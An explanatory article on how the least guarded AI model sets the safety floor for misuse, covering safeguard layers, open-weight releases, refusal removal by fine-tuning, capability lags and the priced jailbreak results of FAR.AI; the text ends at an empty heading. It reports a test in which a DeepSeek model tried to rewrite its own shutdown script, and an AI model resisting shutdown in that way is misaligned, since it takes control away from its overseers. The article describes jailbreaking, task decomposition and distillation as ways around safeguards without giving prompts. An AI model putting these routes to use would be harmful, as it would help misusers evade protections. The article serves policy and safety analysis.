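# How the least guarded AI model limits the safety of all the others

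## Safeguards, open weights and what "weakest" means

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, code or, increasingly, actions on a computer. The companies that build these models don't want people to use them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or developing biological weapons, so they add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Each company designs and tests safeguards for its own models, but a person who wants to misuse AI can use any model in the ecosystem. The ecosystem is every AI model, from every developer, that people can reach at a given date, whether it runs on the developer's computers or on a machine at home.

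This mismatch has led to the claim that, for any particular harmful task, the least guarded model that can do it sets the level of safety for everyone, and other developers' safeguards make little difference. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "guarded" means, which in turn depends on where the model runs.

### The layers on a hosted model

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and receives requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface that other programs use to send requests). Every request and every answer passes through systems that the company controls, so the company can intervene at several points.

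Safeguards can be built into the model itself. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer trains it further on example answers and human ratings, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. This refusal training has never been completely reliable. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers collect jailbreaks and train their models to resist them. But they need specific examples of failure to train against, and attackers keep finding new ones, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts.

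Models do get better at refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a September post about a model the company was preparing to release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, leaving any remaining safeguards to stop it.

The next safeguard is usually a filter, or classifier, which is a separate and often smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers, and steps in when the material is dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one of them was triggered, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions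 on average, but biologists were affected most, because Anthropic had made the biology filter broad enough to catch most questions in their field. The company wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be so harmful.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the filters. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that works across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in its own brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, a safeguard makes misuse harder and more expensive but seldom impossible, and the claim about the least guarded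 model is easiest to understand in those terms.

Companies monitor the use of their models to catch people who misuse them, and some of this monitoring happens after the conversation is over. OpenAI runs what it calls offline detection and, for accounts it considers higher risk, looks at activity beyond the current request. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A company that identifies a malicious user can then close the account. Bengio and colleagues caution that some forms of misuse are difficult to detect and that bans can get in the way of legitimate safety research.

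The layers partly make up for one another's failures. The filter may still catch a jailbreak that works on the model, and a jailbreak that gets past both leaves a record that someone can find later.

### What disappears when a developer publishes the weights

The weights of a model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that turn a request into an answer. A developer can keep them private or can publish them, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. A model of the published sort is an open-weight model. (People often say "open source", a little loosely, since most developers don't publish the training data and code as well.)

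Publishing a model's weights removes most of its safeguards at once. A filter is a separate program, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer has no account to close and no log to read. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that identity checks on users, API filters and oversight of where customers deploy a model no longer work either. All of these need a developer who controls the interface between user and model. According to the guidelines, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out.

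Safety training is also fairly easy to remove. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them onerous. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can restore knowledge that the model never had. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this prevents malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Even then, a user can supply the missing information along with the request.

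A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The main constraint is hardware, because the largest open-weight models take serious computing power, as well as expertise, to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore see the risk from those models as concentrated among well-resourced actors.

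One recent test gives a rough idea of how much the outer layers can contribute. Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters on, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test concerned the model's own misbehaviour, so the figures don't carry over directly to misuse by a person. But someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's guardrails. About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which approval for its hosted service no longer counts as approval to publish the weights. The policy also says that DeepSeek tests any model it plans to publish with the service-level guardrails removed. The company took the document off its website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*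 (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company can quickly withdraw a hosted model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found something equally bad in that model, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a better version and ask people to switch.

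A more drastic case followed in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and the models became available again. Such an order would have had little effect on weights already stored on private hard disks around the world.

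After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the big download sites still puts a significant barrier in the way of casual malicious users. More determined users can get a copy elsewhere.

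A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. The safeguards in published weights also have to withstand every removal method invented later, and the developer can no longer patch them. Some developers therefore release in steps. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

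### How a developer decides that a model is safe to release

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared the written safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies share a basic procedure. A company sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which a model could do severe harm, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put stronger controls on how people can use it and better protect its weights from theft.

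OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of this procedure. A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark of these skills. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor. OpenAI then had experts test it on a hardened browser and operating system, and concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. The company delayed parts of the release, strengthened the safeguards, had its own testers attack them, and judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

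With open weights, the same procedure needs a harsher test, because it must assess what a capable opponent could turn the published model into. Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, describes such a test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Before publishing its model Inkling, it ran its own evaluations, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned the model to see the worst it could do. Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and suspending the release of an open-weight model altogether if it crosses a red line.

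Thinking Machines Lab did consider other models when it asked whether Inkling would add material risk to what existing open-weight models already posed, but its decision was still about Inkling. OpenAI's decision was about whether someone could do severe harm with Astra behind its safeguards. A judgment that Astra is safe may be correct and still tell us little about whether the same person could do the same harm with another model.

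### Least capable and least guarded

In the claim that the weakest model limits the safety of all the others, "the weakest model" means the least guarded one, whose safeguards are easiest to get past or remove. The phrase can also mean the least capable model, which has the least knowledge and fails most often, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Equally capable models can have different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, as it explains in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Mythos 5 isn't necessarily easier to misuse, though, because vetting users is also a safeguard. Anthropic gives it only to partners it has approved, so a criminal would first have to become a partner or steal one's access.

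Other models have safeguards that almost anyone can remove, but these models hardly matter because they can't do the dangerous task. Transformer judged that the guardrails on DeepSeek's v3.2, an older open-weight model, were trivial to remove, but that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous anyway. This is why the claim is limited to models "that can do the task". Which model is relevant depends on the task. For writing a convincing scam email, it may be a small model that runs on a laptop. For the most difficult cyberattacks, only one or two models in the world may be good enough, and as long as that lasts, the safeguards on those models are the ones that matter.

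### The building with several doors

Suppose a building has several doors, each with its own lock and owner. If one owner fits an excellent lock, a burglar will try the other doors, so the excellent lock makes no difference unless the others are about as good. What the burglar wants is only as secure as the weakest lock on a door that leads to it. Doors that lead only to a broom cupboard can be left open.

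The corresponding quantity for AI is the safety floor: the lowest total cost at which someone can get a given harmful task done with the models available. If people could use only one model at a time, it would be

safety floor for a task = the minimum, over all models able to do the task, of (cost of getting past the safeguards + cost of running the model)

Some invented numbers may help. Say that getting the task done costs $10,000 with model A and $200 with model B, while model C answers anything for free but isn't good enough. The floor is $200. If A's developer works hard and doubles its figure to $20,000, the floor is still $200. If B's developer raises its figure to $15,000 instead, and A stays where it was, the floor jumps to $10,000. The same effort can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on which model it goes into. (This assumes that the person knows about B and is able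 to use it, which won't be true of everybody.)

The building is a poor guide in one respect, because people can combine models in a way they can't combine doors. Suppose that C can do the task with some innocent-looking help from A, at a total cost of $50. The floor then drops to $50, even though no one has broken A's safeguards and A's developer might find nothing wrong in its logs. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that it becomes uncertain how effective safeguards are once models interact with other models and tools.

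That leaves three routes by which one model can undercut another's safeguards. The first is switching, in which a person refused by one model takes the same request to a model that will comply. The second is splitting, which papers on the subject usually call decomposition. A person divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless and sends them to different models, or to one model in separate requests. A well-guarded, capable model can then do the difficult parts that seem innocent, and a badly guarded one can do the parts that the first would refuse.

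A slower method is to fine-tune a weaker, less guarded model on answers that a strong model is willing to give. The weaker model gains some of the strong model's ability but not its safeguards. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is the reason for the third filter on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already caught large-scale attempts to copy its models this way, and it feared that other developers would release models with near-frontier abilities but without appropriate safeguards.

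## How capable the least guarded models are

How much open-weight models lower the safety floor depends on what they can do once someone has removed their refusals, and developers seldom publish that information. They mostly test models in the form they plan to release, and in those tests a model that refuses to answer looks much like one that doesn't know the answer.

### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

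The direct way to measure it would be to ask both versions for help with real attacks and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They measured two simpler things and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The researchers measured accuracy with a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so that a refusal wouldn't count as ignorance. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers wrote about 1,100 of these requests with the help of an AI model and used another model to judge the responses.

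They then tried this on five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) On the biology questions, accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest model to around 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests the models answered from typically under 5% to as much as 95%.

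Based on these rounded figures, the smallest model scores about 0.03 at 5% compliance and the largest about 0.04, so they look equally safe. At 95% compliance, they score about 0.52 and 0.81. The larger model's score rises more because it has more knowledge to share once it stops refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

This is only a proxy. It assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and picking the right option in a test is very different from helping someone carry out an attack. The models are also old and had fairly simple safeguards. Some ways of removing refusals lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in the larger models. Another way caused almost no loss. The gap grew because refusal training left the knowledge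 in place, and that reason matters more today than the size of the gap in these particular models.

A small gap doesn't always mean a model is safe. A model that never refuses has no gap, because it has no refusals to remove. How well the stripped model performs matters more for judging the risk of misuse.

Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports for frontier open-weight models include no tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's tests of Inkling and OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models are two exceptions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI fine-tuned the gpt-oss models adversarially and reported that they still didn't reach OpenAI's high capability thresholds.

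### Refusals don't survive determined tampering

The safety gap would matter less if refusals were hard to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this by tampering with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried up to 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

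The researchers counted a result only if the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, it is easy to produce a model that agrees to everything but is useless. When they pushed for harmfulness alone, one 8-billion-parameter model's score on the general test dropped from 59% to 18%.

Even with the condition, all 21 models ended up above 0.74. Five of them were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened against attack. The hardening mostly made no difference. One method did lower the worst score by 0.12, but before any tampering that model got only about 18% on the general test, against 45% for the ordinary version. (Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.)

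The defences did better against a weaker attack. One carefully tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence in the same comparison left a score of at least 0.82. Such defences may stop a careless attacker, but not one who keeps trying.

Hossain and colleagues worked mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by today's standards and probably of little use for a serious attack. "Leading" is therefore a generous description of the 21 models in the University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The researchers also made preliminary checks on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, and could tamper with them about as easily. They looked only at refusals and didn't test the more promising defence, which is to leave hazardous material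 out of the training data.

Anthropic researchers removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3, one of the most capable current open-weight models, and it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a capable attacker can remove refusals from published weights, and to ask how capable the models are without them.

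### GLM-5.2 and the closed models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model. Three outside organisations tested it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. The first part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 needed some technical background, and the hardest 8 would normally need a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

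GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part was a simulated 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a company network. AISI estimated that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models in the first place.

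Combining the two parts, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheap. AISI worked out the price of a network attack that used 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word):

| Model | One long run on the simulated network |
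|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. A low price is also little help if the run fails. Still, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were low on both parts of the safety floor, which are the effort needed to get past safeguards and the cost of running the model. AISI met few refusals, and none delayed it for long.

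AISI cautions that the simulated network had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean success against a well-defended company. AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and considers the seven-month figure the weaker evidence. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than cyber.

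*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered more subjects. It rates GLM-5.2 as equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber ability. Some of GLM-5.2's scores are shown below, in per cent, beside those of three stronger closed models. Claude Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners.

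| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Olympiad-level science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
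| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored close to full marks on mathematics and science questions, as did the other three models. It was far behind in building attacks, scoring barely more than half as much as GPT-5.5.

However, CAISI ran these tests with the closed models' outer filters switched off, so the figures show what those models can do, which is more than the public can get from them. CAISI later tested safeguards on the public versions. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step. It did refuse most of a separate set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it resisted publicly known jailbreaks moderately well. It seems to have reacted more to openly malicious wording than to the work itself.

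GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. It also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so its results are a lower bound on what someone could get from the weights.

The third organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test with it. The two models may be similar in ability, but an ordinary user can get much more help with hacking from GLM-5.2.

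Closed models also have weak spots. According to the same article, the non-profit FAR.AI tested two hosted models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. For some tasks, the least guarded model may well be a hosted one, at least until its developer patches it.

### GLM-5.3 and after

AISI had warned that its July figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A partial answer came in August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks.

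Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, its model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the browser-attack test in the table above, Z.ai ranked its model behind only those two among the models it tested.

Outside tests give a more mixed picture of how capable GLM-5.3 is, but they agree that it was a large step up. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once and the other ten never. No open-weight model that Irregular has tested had done better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled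 tests, researchers say* (2026).

At the end of September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to trusted defenders because of what it could do. In their view, models of that kind "have now arrived" for everyone. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

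Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this comparison. But Fasano and colleagues could cite CAISI's judgment, made twelve days earlier, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI also used the model to produce working browser attacks, at about $1,000 each.

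GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By October, the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and Mantell and Stewart advise caution with them.

### Why the lag isn't a single number

From these scores, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag is 6 to 7 months. Part of the apparent loss of ground since AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from the date used to count the lag. AISI measured the time between two release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting from the model's release in August would give a lag of roughly four or five months for the same score.

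Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high, and counts the days since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

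The lag also varies a good deal between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on release, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

Estimates of the average lag also depend on the method. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the same index and arrived at about a year. A short lag can still mean a sizable difference in ability. The four months corresponded to about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months.

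The gap also depends on the subject. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber. By the autumn this seemed to have reversed, with Kimi K3.1 Pro two months behind in general ability and GLM-5.3 further behind in cyber. Different groups made these estimates with different tests, so the comparison is rough. A developer can also train for one subject, as Z.ai did, and close the gap there without catching up elsewhere.

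There is much less evidence for biology. SaferAI's estimate of a "few months" is the most direct. CAISI's olympiad-level science test, on which GLM-5.2 was 5 to 9 points behind the closed models, mixes biology with physics and chemistry and has nothing to do with weapons. CAISI's sensitive biology questions measured how willing models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, not how much they knew. A lag measured on the cyber tests may not hold for biology.

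The length of the task matters at least as much. In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the long network attack. One likely reason is that small weaknesses add up. Suppose a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ends the attempt. It will finish about 52% of the time. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only about 19% of the time. Real models can notice mistakes and try again, so their results won't match this calculation exactly. AISI couldn't tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they were worse at keeping a long plan going.

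Tests on ordinary office work provide similar evidence. Epoch AI gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and that the open-weight models struggled even with those. Benchmarks made of short questions probably overstate how well open-weight models can carry a long attack through to the end.

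Some months after a closed model first becomes able to do a dangerous task, an open-weight model may be able to do it too, which would lower the safety floor for that task. AISI regards this lag as a chance for defenders to prepare. Based on the estimates above, the lag is perhaps four to seven months for hacking, and probably longer for the longest attacks. The lag for biology isn't known precisely.

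### Models with the safeguards already removed

Someone who wants an unguarded model can download one ready-made. In July 2026, the site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as stripped of their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker.

The number is a poor measure of danger, since nobody seems to have counted how many of the 6,500 come from models capable enough to matter. But in the autumn Stokel-Walker found modified versions of two such models on the site, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the latest leader in general ability, and its weights had been public for only about a week. The maker of one GLM-5.3 version says it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

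Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly advertised for use in attacks, but it left similar ones up and didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime, and security researchers have legitimate uses for it. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries that mass distribution puts models without safeguards within everyone else's reach.

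Even the expensive hardware that the largest models need is becoming less of an obstacle, because at least one start-up now offers a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed (商傳媒, *AI安全擔憂之際*, 2026).

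## Switching to the easiest model that can do the task

The simplest way around a well-guarded model is to paste the refused request into an unguarded one. How well this works depends on the task, because the unguarded model may not be good enough to do it.

### The floor at each level of difficulty

Suppose that a single number measures both how capable a model is and how difficult a task is, so that a model can do any task whose difficulty is no higher than its capability. The safety floor for people who use one model at a time then depends on the difficulty d of the task:

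F(d) = the minimum, over all models with capability of at least d, of (cost of getting past the safeguards + cost of running the model)

This example uses three invented models. Model A has a capability of 90 and costs $14,000 to break. Model B has a capability of 85 and costs $300 to break. Both are hosted, and the cost of using them is negligible. Model C is an open-weight model with a capability of 65. Someone has already removed its safeguards, so the only cost is $50 to run it.

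All three models can do a task of difficulty 60. C is the cheapest, so the floor is $50. At difficulty 80, C isn't good enough, so the floor is B's $300. At 88, only A can do it, and the floor is $14,000. Above 90, no model can do the task.

Now suppose that a new version of C comes out with a capability of 82 and the same running cost.

| Difficulty of the task | Floor with C at 65 | Floor with C at 82 |
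|---|---|---|
| 60 | $50 | $50 |
| 80 | $300 | $50 |
| 84 | $300 | $300 |
| 88 | $14,000 | $14,000 |

The floor at difficulty 80 drops to $50, even though A and B are as hard to break as before. B's safeguards have lost most of their value. Making B as expensive to break as A would have raised the floor for every task between difficulty 65 and 85 with the old C, but with the new C it raises the floor only between 82 and 85.

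Strong safeguards still matter when no easier model can do the task. A's safeguards are as useful as ever for tasks between 85 and 90, which no other model can do. This may not last. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so a model like C will probably reach 88 in time.

A capable model can also lower the floor for many more tasks than it can raise it for. If someone found a way to get anything out of A for $20, the floor would fall to $20 for every task up to 90, including the easy ones. Good safeguards on A raise the floor only for the few tasks that A alone can do.

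Switching matters more because the most capable models weren't always the hardest to jailbreak in tests that Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described at the end of 2025. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the differences in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Developers had made models safer by working on safeguards, and greater capability alone added little safety.

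Real models also don't have a single capability score. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such a model might be "capable enough" for a difficult chemistry task but not for a much easier hacking task. F(d) therefore needs a separate capability score for each kind of task.

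Two models that can both do a task may not be equally useful. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a hosted model can give a misuser an advantage by running on faster hardware or coming with better tools, even if open-weight models are generally as good. Switching away from the hosted model would then slow the person down, and the dollar figures above don't include that delay.

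### What it cost to break four hosted models

In July 2026, FAR.AI put prices on real safeguards in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They built the jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

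The researchers had 72 harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so they began with eight requests per subject, dropped any jailbreak that worked on fewer than half, and repeated this with 24 new requests. They tested only the remaining jailbreaks on the full 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of all the requests in at least one subject.

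The high bar makes sense because a serious project involves many questions, and getting one answer by luck doesn't help much. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so one that costs $300 to find adds $3 to each request if the finder uses it for 100. If the finder shares it, other people can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
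|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The tester's experience made a large difference against the two weaker models but none against the two stronger ones. On Grok 4.5, one of the weaker models, about 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of those the tester chose.

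Unlike the other prices, the "over $14,000" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend, if a universal jailbreak of this type exists at all. Nobody broke either model for that amount. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 in 1,000, and Timm and colleagues applied this sort of reasoning to an unsuccessful search. A longer search without success would have produced a higher figure.

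The low prices are rough too. The $58 is the money spent on random jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 divided by the number that were universal. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of checking that a jailbreak is reliable. It gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology. An attacker who tested every candidate in full, without a quick check first, would pay $719 instead of $102 to break Grok 4.5 in chemistry. The order of the models stayed the same under all the researchers' assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

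In biology, they found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly describes the $58 attack as working in every subject. The tester had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break in the other subjects, or easier. Among these four models, the lowest cost of a universal jailbreak was around $100 in chemistry and at least $14,000 in biology. A developer can evidently guard one subject well while leaving another almost unguarded.

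### What the prices leave out
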